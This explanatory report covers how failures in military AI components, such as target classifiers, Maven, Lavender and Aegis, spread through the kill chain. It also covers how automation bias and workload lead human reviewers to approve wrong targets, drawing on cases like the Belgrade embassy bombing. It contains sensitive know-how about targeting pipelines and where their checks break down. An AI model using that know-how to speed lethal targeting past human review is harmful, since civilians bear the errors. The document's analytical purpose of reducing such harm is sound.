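# How AI Failures in Military Systems Affect Missions and Operators' Trust

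## What counts as an AI failure, a successful mission and trust in a military system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, identify aircraft on radar, rank possible targets, summarise intercepted messages and steer drones. The AI is one component of a larger system that includes sensors, radio links, weapons, written procedures and people. An AI component is the part that classifies, predicts, recommends or steers by automated inference. Its errors can spoil an operation, kill the wrong people, and change how much soldiers rely on the system the next time they use it.

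Such systems are now ordinary equipment. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, the US military's flagship AI platform for intelligence and targeting, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of the vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and such machines is older than Maven and comes from some forty years of research on autopilots, alarms and other automation.

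### Where militaries use AI

Engineers build these components in two main ways. In rule-based automation, they specify the conditions for each output. In machine learning, they supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of military systems, traces military decision aids back to hand-built decision trees in the 1970s. Developers now increasingly train these aids on data.

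Current target recognition software uses machine learning to search video, thermal images or radar returns for targets such as tanks, aircraft and soldiers. Some of it runs on an analyst's workstation and some inside the weapon. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, carries an algorithm that can lock on to a fixed target without the operator. Its developers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that 800,000 frames would last a little over nine hours at cinema speed, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and their crews. The comparison is loose, since well-chosen stills hold more variety than continuous film, but it does show that a large number of training images is weak evidence of reliability.

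The older, rule-based kind of AI is used mainly in automated air defence. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis follow aircraft and missiles by radar and can give each radar track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. The rules use the track's position, speed and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio challenge. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems' modes. In manual identification, a person evaluates the track and assigns the identity. In semi-automatic engagement, the system selects and ranks the threats, and a person fires. In automatic engagement, the system fires at whatever meets the set parameters unless a person halts it. Aegis can also remove tracks from the display when they fit the criteria for clutter such as weather, so the rules partly determine what the crew can see.

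A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, which the person can accept or reject. Maven is the best-known example in targeting. It combines machine learning with data integration, and at one US headquarters in 2024 it drew on 179 separate data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* People can check the labels that its image-recognition models assign. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that an Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Israel's Lavender scores how likely individuals are to pose a threat, based partly on patterns in their phone calls and changes of address. Because a person formally makes the decision, such software has drawn less regulation than weapons have. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, notes that the Pentagon's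 main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover it.

Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and generate new text, have more recently come into use in intelligence work to translate, summarize and draft. An interviewee told Good Morning America (2026) that around 2019 an AI model could count twenty people in a drone photograph. The interviewee said a current model can also report that none of them were there the day before, describe the vehicle and weapons near them, and almost write the first draft of the report. That draft contains many more claims than the count did, and an analyst has to check each one separately.

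Self-steering vehicles range from cheap drones to jet aircraft. Several Ukrainian firms sell "last-mile" modules that guide a drone to its target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Larger uncrewed aircraft are being developed to fly as wingmen directed by a human pilot, and swarms of small drones may eventually coordinate among themselves. Weapons that choose a target within tight preset limits, such as missiles that home on radar transmitters, have existed for decades, while newer flight software may learn air combat by trial and reward in simulation.

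*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, treats AI as a form of highly capable automation and concludes that the difficulties known from research on autopilots and alarms carry over. Operators are in much the same position with either technology. They watch a machine do a task they used to do, often without understanding how it works, and are slower to notice and grasp a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that people also over-rely on newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, although the size and persistence of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

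Older studies are a better guide to how people treat a machine's advice than to when that advice will be wrong, because learned models fail differently from rule-based systems. Engineers can trace an error in a rule-based system to a specific rule. A learned model may fail on a scene unlike its training data, and bias in that data can go unnoticed because nobody can easily inspect the model's logic. Wood and colleagues add that an objection to one type of military AI often does not apply to another.

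### Failure as the operator meets it

Engineers usually sort failures by cause. For the person at the screen, what matters first is what the failure looks like.

| Failure | What the operator gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A report of something that is not there | A drone detector flags a flock of birds |
| Miss | No report of something that is there | A camouflaged launcher passes under the camera unmarked |
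| Wrong label | A real object with the wrong identity | An ambulance appears as a troop carrier |
| Stale or fabricated information | A statement that is no longer true, or never was | A summary cites an intercept that does not exist |
| Misleading confidence | A score that misstates how often the output is right | Labels marked "90%" turn out right six times in ten |
| Loss of function | No output, or no control | Jamming cuts a drone's link and navigation |

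These failures vary widely in how easy they are to catch. Loss of function is usually obvious. A false alarm gives the operator something to check, but a miss does not. Fabricated information may be the most difficult, because it arrives in the same form as genuine information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output rather than obvious breakdown.

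Making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. The balance between them depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the target is present. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and one vehicle in a hundred on a road is hostile. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About five in six alarms will be false, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) blamed designers' neglect of the base rate for many of the false alarms that lead people to stop using automation.

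An output can also be correct given its inputs and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a targeting database lists a building as an enemy command post. The image software matches the building, the coordinates are exact, and the recommended munition suits the structure, but the staff moved out a month ago and families now live there. A test of the software against its own database would find no fault. An enemy can cause the same kind of error deliberately by feeding false signals to a sensor, and an operator can cause it by accident. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with an airliner that hit a mountain after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon and the flight computer turned towards it as instructed.

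An AI failure is an output, or a missing output, that is wrong about the world in a way that matters to the task, whether the cause is the model, the data or the connection between them. This definition is better than one limited to software defects, which would leave out failures with other causes.

### What a mission achieves and what it costs

Mission outcome means the results of an operation, including whether the force reached its objective, how many of its own people and machines it lost, how many civilians it harmed, how long the operation took, and whether commanders had to call it off. Fratricide, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, counts against the outcome even if the attack also destroys the enemy target.

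These dimensions can move in opposite directions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in which a decision-support system has paired a target with a suitable weapon when news arrives that the target is about to leave. The analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The system offers one, with a munition that has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of the harm to people nearby. If the commander accepts, both the chance of hitting the target and the expected harm to civilians rise. The software has done what the analyst asked, and whether the mission has gone better depends on how the commander weighs those two changes.

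Official figures tend to cover only some dimensions of mission success. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified to Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the campaign against Iran, and had shortened targeting timelines. The testimony covers volume and speed, but not how many targets were correctly identified or how the strikes affected people living nearby.

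Judging an outcome also requires comparing it with the results people get without the AI. Software that mislabels one vehicle in fifty raises the error rate if analysts working alone mislabel one in two hundred, but lowers it if they mislabel one in ten.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "the crew trusted the system" can describe a feeling or an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work builds on, distinguishes the two. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of using the machine's output. Trustworthiness is the machine's actual capability.

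Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence. A person forms beliefs about the machine from experience, displays and what colleagues say. Those beliefs produce an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they do not. An operator who trusts an automatic mode may have no time to switch it on, and one who distrusts it may use it anyway because three missiles are inbound and nobody can track them all by hand. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what operators did.

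Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual reliability in the conditions at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An analyst who trusts a model that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a drone crew might reasonably trust the autopilot but not the target recognition, or trust the target recognition over desert but not over snow. A crew with one general opinion of the drone could be well calibrated on average and still badly misjudge a particular function or situation.

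Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglect or under-use of it. They define abuse as designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse among operators.

A bad result does not by itself prove that an operator relied on a system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). Dzindolet and colleagues assume that a rational decision maker would rely on an aid whenever doing so can be expected to increase gains or reduce losses. By that standard, an officer who follows a highly reliable system on the one occasion when it errs may have made a good decision and been unlucky. Yet researchers often measure misuse by counting errors case by case, as Dzindolet and colleagues do, so the same officer can meet the rational standard and still be counted as misusing the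 system.

### Accepting wrong output and rejecting right output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who coined the term, called it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, an imagery analyst might accept a system's label of "missile launcher" without opening last week's photographs of the same site. The habit is hard to break partly because the label is often right and the shortcut saves time.

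When the system's output is wrong, automation bias leads to one of two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an analyst nominates a water tanker for a strike because the system labeled it a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a guard overlooks figures on a base's perimeter camera feed because the intrusion alarm has not sounded.

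Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, after fifty uneventful flights, a drone operator who is supposed to compare the navigation display with the terrain every minute might do so only every ten minutes, and the aircraft could drift across a border between checks.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a maintenance chief may overrule a program's forecasts of engine failure even though the program's record is better than the chief's own, and a helicopter may then be unable to fly when a unit needs it. The comparison with the alternative is essential because ignoring a machine can also be reasonable. A gunner who ignores an alarm that has been false five times out of six may be weighing the evidence sensibly or may be about to let a real drone through.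 Whether ignoring the alarm is sensible depends on how much time and effort a check would take and what the drone could hit.

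## How does an error in one AI component become a failed mission?

A wrong label on a screen does no harm until a person or other software acts on it. Several steps usually lie between the label and the weapon, and any of them can stop the error. Armed forces call the whole sequence a kill chain and divide it in various ways. Dividing it into seven steps helps to trace errors: sensor, classifier, data fusion, recommendation, human review, action and damage assessment.

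### From sensor to damage assessment

Suppose a drone films a farm truck at dusk near a front line. The truck is carrying irrigation pipes, and the software labels it a rocket launcher.

The error begins with a dim picture in which the pipes look like launch tubes. A second sensor, or another pass from a different angle, might show what they are, but no later step can restore detail that the camera never recorded. Bad sensor data can have mundane causes. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist whose 2026 book traces Maven's history, said that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt the software's tracking of a ship. Errors in position are harder to notice because the picture looks normal.

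The classifier turns the picture into a label and a confidence score, even if its training data held few farm trucks at dusk. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that a trained model returns a prediction for any input, however far from its training examples. The score can also be high when the label is wrong. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. However, users can sometimes notice when a model is failing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers testing Maven in Army exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it.

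Data fusion combines the label with other reports about the same place. A phone-location feed might show that the truck set out from a farm, which would expose the mistake. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency responsible for Maven's image models, told a 2025 conference that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data (Defense One, 2025). But fusion can make a false label seem better supported. If the drone's report has reached two databases, the software may count it as two sightings. It may also attribute a real enemy radio signal to the truck when the signal came from a kilometre away.

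The recommendation step ranks the supposed launcher against other targets and pairs it with a weapon. CSIS describes a Maven demonstration in which the user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. Those figures help the user choose an aircraft but are irrelevant to whether the target is a launcher, yet they make the error look more credible than a label alone would. Requiring a second, different kind of evidence before the software proposes a strike could stop the error at this step.

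A human reviewer can check an alert by opening the original footage, asking for another pass or comparing last week's pictures of the road. Much more than the rule requiring their approval affects how often reviewers do this and why they sometimes accept a wrong alert. There may also be fewer people in a position to notice an error. Manson told Hendrix that people used to be present at six points in the decision cycle she studied in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor.

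During the action, a pilot may recognise the pipes and abort. A guided weapon without such a final check will hit the farm truck precisely. New errors can also occur at this stage. Manson describes US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 who called in a strike with a device whose battery had run out. When the device restarted, it reset the coordinates to its own position, and the strike hit the troops. This could have happened even if their judgement about the enemy was sound.

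Damage assessment is the last chance to discover the mistake, but it can easily hide the mistake instead. The drone now films a burnt vehicle. An analyst who checks only whether the weapon destroyed its target will record one launcher destroyed, while checking what the vehicle was carrying may reveal the pipes. Maven can store such assessments, so a wrong entry could later be used as evidence of enemy activity on that road or as a labelled example for training the next model.

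### What gets lost when results move on

Most of these steps pass on less information than they receive. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that records civilian casualties, shows how this can happen. Software intercepts a text message and translates it as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A second program gives the phone's owner a risk score of seven out of ten, the minimum for the system to classify him as a member of the opposing army. With three minutes to decide, the analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the classification. Command receives an intelligence report and signs off quickly. A commander who sees only the conclusion cannot know that the score only just met the threshold or that nobody checked the translation.

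Dropping the scores matters because uncertainty grows with each judgement in the chain. Suppose one program assigns an 80 percent probability that a vehicle is a launcher, another assigns 80 percent to its being the same vehicle a drone saw yesterday, and a third assigns 80 percent to yesterday's vehicle having left an enemy base. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If each program passes on only a "yes", the last person in the chain sees three confirmations, even though there is about a 49 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

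Information about where data came from can be lost in the same way. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives the example of a weapon that navigates by landmarks. If someone labels the elevation of a turning point as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, the weapon will probably fly into the ground. The number looks reasonable, and only the original survey would reveal the wrong unit.

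Engineers can make the software pass along its scores and sources. They can also design it to estimate its own uncertainty, alert the operator and hand back control, which *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) calls metacognition. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. The Air Force model that had 90 percent confidence but 25 percent accuracy would have raised few alerts.

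### A thousand tracked objects

Suppose a system tracks 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile, and a human reviews its alerts. The classifier detects 90 percent of the hostile objects, producing 18 correct alerts and 2 misses. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, producing 49 false alerts. The reviewer therefore receives 67 alerts, of which 27 percent are correct.

What happens next depends on which alerts the reviewer rejects. The table rounds to whole objects.

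| Reviewer | Hostile objects approved | Harmless objects approved | Hostile objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alert | 18 | 49 | 2 |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts and no correct ones | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Rejects 10% of false alerts and no correct ones | 18 | 44 | 2 |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts and 40% of correct ones | 11 | 10 | 9 |

All four arrangements use the same software and have a human in the loop, but the number of harmless objects approved for attack ranges from 10 to 49. The reviewer who rejects only a tenth of the false alerts does barely better than one who approves everything.

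The suspicious reviewer in the last row approves 10 harmless objects as targets, the same number as the careful reviewer, so an inquiry that counted only wrongful strikes would rate the two equally. But the suspicious reviewer also rejects 7 of the 18 hostile objects that the software found. The software missed another 2, so 9 of the 20 hostile objects remain. If those 9 are incoming drones, the unit may lose more from this reviewer's rejections than from the software's errors.

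### Checks that share a weakness

The table treats the reviewer's judgement as separate from the classifier's, but in practice the reviewer often looks at the same picture, and pipes that resemble launch tubes at dusk may fool both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once because they depend on the same thing.

Suppose two checks each miss one wrong target in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one wrong target in a hundred. But if both look up the address in the same database, an error there makes both fail, so the combined miss rate stays at one in ten, and repeating the lookup would not lower it.

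US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 after an error passed through a chain of people, maps and databases. The CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The embassy had moved there in 1996. According to officials in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, a 1992 map showed no building at the new site, and a 1997 map showed an unidentified building there but still placed the embassy in the old part of the city. One official said the military relies on intelligence databases because maps go out of date, but the databases had not recorded the move either.

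CIA (1999) told its staff that month that the Pentagon's extensive process for validating, checking and approving targets had not caught the error. That July, the CIA's director told Congress in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (Tenet, 1999) that database shortcomings and procedural errors were to blame, and that the agency had no guidelines for officers doing this kind of targeting work. Pickering (1999), in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, told the Chinese government that nobody at any stage had realised that the bombs were aimed at the embassy. A diplomat who had visited the new embassy could have caught the mistake, because they would have known its location without relying on the maps or databases.

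Modern targeting platforms make shared sources harder to spot. A screen may combine well over a hundred data feeds, but several of them can repeat the same outdated entry. Former officials have blamed such outdated data for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Independent errors make failure more likely when a single error is enough to spoil the result. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that is right on 95 percent of images, used on items that need up to 30 images each. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a 30-image item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. If glare tends to spoil all 30 images of the same item, the errors are concentrated on fewer items and more items have none. Shared causes can therefore make failures rarer, but they can also make each failure more likely to pass every check.

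### More targets and less time for each

If the careful reviewer from the table has an eight-hour shift to check the 67 alerts, each gets about seven minutes. If the system tracks 5,000 objects, with the same error rates and the same share of hostile objects, it raises 335 alerts and the reviewer has 86 seconds for each. A reviewer who stays just as careful wrongly approves 49 alerts about harmless objects, up from 10. If the reviewer rushes and rejects only 10 percent of false alerts instead of 80 percent, that number rises to about 220. Wrongful approvals have then increased twenty-twofold for a fivefold increase in alerts, although the classifier is no worse than before.

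The fivefold rise is realistic. According to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson added that the ability to verify or cross-check was quietly eroding. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Whitworth as saying that, during an exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

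Army leaders have also set a goal of making 1,000 decisions in one hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, according to Probasco. If a cell of 20 people, the size the Army tested, did nothing else in that hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be plenty of time to dismiss an empty field but far too little to establish who is inside a building.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) gives some evidence of what review feels like at such a pace. It quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid bursts: "Accept. Accept. Accept." During the war in Ukraine, the same Army corps passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces in a day. Neither detail shows how many of the acceptances were wrong, since an officer may agree quickly because the cases are easy.

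Faster software could leave more time for review. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the gathering and the number of targets stays the same, each target can get far more scrutiny. That depends on how commanders use the saved time, and meeting the Army's 1,000-decision goal would use much of it on additional targets.

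### Looking for failures where people and machines meet

Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses the system. In failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies this method to the points where people and AI exchange information.

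The method has five steps. The analyst first draws a diagram of who does what, in what order, with separate lanes for the person and the machine. The analyst then marks every point where information crosses between lanes, applies a general list of possible failures to each crossing, and rewrites those failures to fit the particular system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

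The general list comes from two sets of questions. One concerns the person's intent, and asks whether people will use the output as its designer meant them to. The other concerns the machine's behaviour:

- How often is the output acceptable?
- Do the bad outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input change the output a great deal?
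- How does the system handle and report uncertainty?
- Does performance fall off gradually at the edge of the conditions it was built for?

Larwood and colleagues analyze an invented air traffic control system. Their example was prompted by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a heavily loaded controller missed an opportunity to land it earlier. In the invented system, an AI component recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They examine the moment when the recommended sequence appears and the controller reads it. The sequence might change too often to follow, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand.

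The analysts then trace the recommendation that makes no sense. It immediately wastes time, which cancels the software's benefit. If it happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the system without trying to understand it (disuse), or may instead follow recommendations without understanding them (misuse). Tracing backwards, the analysts find that the cause could be data at the edge of the conditions the system was built for, or a sequence that changes with every small change in the input. Possible remedies include a warning near that edge, training, and monitoring for unusual patterns in what controllers accept.

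The analysis also shows where a design can damp or amplify an error. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off. Analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. Two unstable components in a row can make the flicker worse. Designers can steady the output with hysteresis, a rule that changes the display only after a clear change in the input. But this can also hide a warning, because flicker can be a sign that the model is close to its limit.

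Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive, that they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing, and that the method does not replace human-factors or safety engineering. The method is also qualitative. Analysts can use it to identify misuse and disuse as possible results of the same fault, but they must observe real operators to learn which will occur and how often. An outdated database appears in the analysis only if somebody thought to draw it on the diagram.

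Faults can also combine, and the number of possible combinations makes them hard to check. Nagy and Miller list 31 root causes of AI failure and at least 15 weapon functions that they could affect, which gives 465 cases to examine. Checking every pair of cases would take almost 108,000 tests. The Belgrade bombing resulted from at least two faults together, a wrong identification and a database that could not reveal the error.

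### Why component accuracy is a poor guide to the mission

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed the software correctly identifying objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30 percent. Its training data was heavily weighted towards deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. More recently, *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, described a similar drop between places. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground.

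Developers have retrained the models many times since. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the early algorithms suited neither Ukraine's snow nor its tanks, and that the US team had contractors retrain them overnight. Newer public figures are mostly about speed. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, which covers Maven's management, describes a good year as one in which processing delay improves by 80 percent. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency in charge has also introduced a standard evaluation form and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's criteria, but an error rate would be more informative to outsiders.

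Even with a current figure, most of the outcome would still be unknown. A 60 percent rate for identifying objects does not include false alerts, so nobody can calculate from it what share of alerts was right. Software with that rate can also find more objects than analysts who identify 84 percent of those in the footage they watch. If the analysts have time to watch only half the footage, they will identify about 42 percent of all the objects, while software that runs on all of it will identify 60 percent.

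Overall accuracy can mislead even more. The classifier in the thousand-object example is right about 95 percent of the time, but a program that never raised an alert would be right 98 percent of the time and would miss every hostile object. If the same classifier faced an armoured column where 500 of 1,000 objects were hostile, 95 percent of its alerts would be correct, up from 27 percent.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Johnson presents results from a Naval Postgraduate School thesis in which models predicted whether a ship would win a simulated fight against a drone swarm. For one way of fighting, each model made 35 predictions. One model was right in 27 cases, and all 8 of its errors were predicted defeats that turned out to be victories. Another was right in 30, but 2 of its 5 errors were predicted victories that ended in defeat. A captain would have reason to prefer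 the less accurate model. Thirty-five runs are too few to rank the two, but they show how a more accurate model can make more dangerous mistakes. The harm an error causes also depends on location. People in the US military argued to Manson that a miss hits civilians in a city but water at sea.

Two episodes involving Maven illustrate how weakly a detection predicts the result. Kraus reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, yet during a live raid it found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven also detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in a strike, in which two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm.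 Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected this claim and never released the results of a second review.

In the Syrian case, the detection was correct because there was a vehicle on the road, but the mission depended on who was inside, which detecting a vehicle could not show. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This does not show that Maven increased the harm, since civilian deaths also depend on where and how often a force attacks. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified (Shabibi, 2026), so outsiders cannot compare the strikes that used them with those that did not.

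## Why do operators accept wrong machine output?

In the example of the thousand tracked objects, one reviewer approved 10 harmless objects and another approved 44, although both used the same software. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied why reviewers differ like this, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and with doctors. They have four main explanations for why people accept wrong output: accepting it saves effort, people treat the machine as an authority, they feel that it shares their responsibility, and they turn their attention to other work while it runs. All four can operate at once, but whether a remedy works depends on which dominates. A second reviewer, for instance, helps little if people check less carefully when someone else is checking too.

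### An experiment with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The experimenters told participants that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right, so participants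 could have caught any of the aid's mistakes by checking them.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still made fewer errors overall than participants without it. The table shows the average number of errors per participant, calculated from the averages in Skitka's report.

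| Type of event | Number of events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was correct | 88 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Aid gave no announcement | 6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 0 | 3.9 |
| All events (rounded) | 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

The aid raised participants' chance of missing an event it did not announce from 3 percent to 41 percent, but it cut their total errors by almost a third. Citing only one of these results can make the aid look dangerous or harmless. The net benefit depends on how often the aid is wrong. If participants had behaved the same way with an aid that was wrong on about one event in five, the benefit would have disappeared.

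The total also gives every error the same weight. If following a wrong instruction is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as any other error, the group with the aid did worse. In targeting, the difference can easily be larger than that, because a wrong approval can kill a family, while a missed truck may turn up again the next day.

The human check added little. The aid was right on 88 events, and the people using it were right on 88.7. They caught between five and six of its 12 errors but made about five errors on events that it had announced correctly. Similarly, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse on judgement tasks than the AI alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine can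 give a false sense of security for this reason.

Participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. Its instructions were right 94 percent of the time, but participants guessed 82 percent on average. Overtrust therefore seems unlikely to explain why they followed the wrong ones.

### Saving effort

With a good aid, nearly every check confirms what the screen already showed. A person who stops checking therefore saves effort on every case and only occasionally accepts an error. *Check the box!*, an experiment with AI recommendations about job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the recommendations affected the quality of their decisions.

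Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the contradicting evidence, or may have looked and given it less weight because it did not come from the computer. Skitka tried to separate these two explanations. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

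On average, people did not favour the computer when the gauges were more reliable, which they would have done if they discounted gauges simply for being gauges. Most chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no clear preference. Another 69 students showed no overall preference for the computer in a story about a car's warning system. Skitka took this as evidence that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check.

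That inference is reasonable for gauges, but it may not extend much further. The students read stories that plainly stated the contradiction and the reliability of each source, and they had no other task. No targeting screen states how reliable last week's photograph is. The averages also hide some variation among the students. In the airliner story, some consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

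### Treating the machine as an authority

People sometimes follow a machine even when the evidence contradicting it is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

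| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the mammogram on the screen, so a lack of evidence alone cannot explain why they followed the wrong suggestions. But a mammogram is harder to read than a gauge, and when the image is ambiguous, a confident rating from a credible source can determine what the radiologist thinks it shows. The percentages do not predict what happens in a clinic, because the suggestions were created for the experiment and a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one. Correct suggestions may also have widened each gap by helping the radiologists, since the comparison is not with radiologists working alone.

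Doctors in ordinary practice appear to reject wrong machine output more often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. They may have rejected the rest because they could compare the trace with the patient.

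Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. In one of Mosier's studies, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Long service with a reliable system may teach people to recognise faults but also lead them to expect very few.

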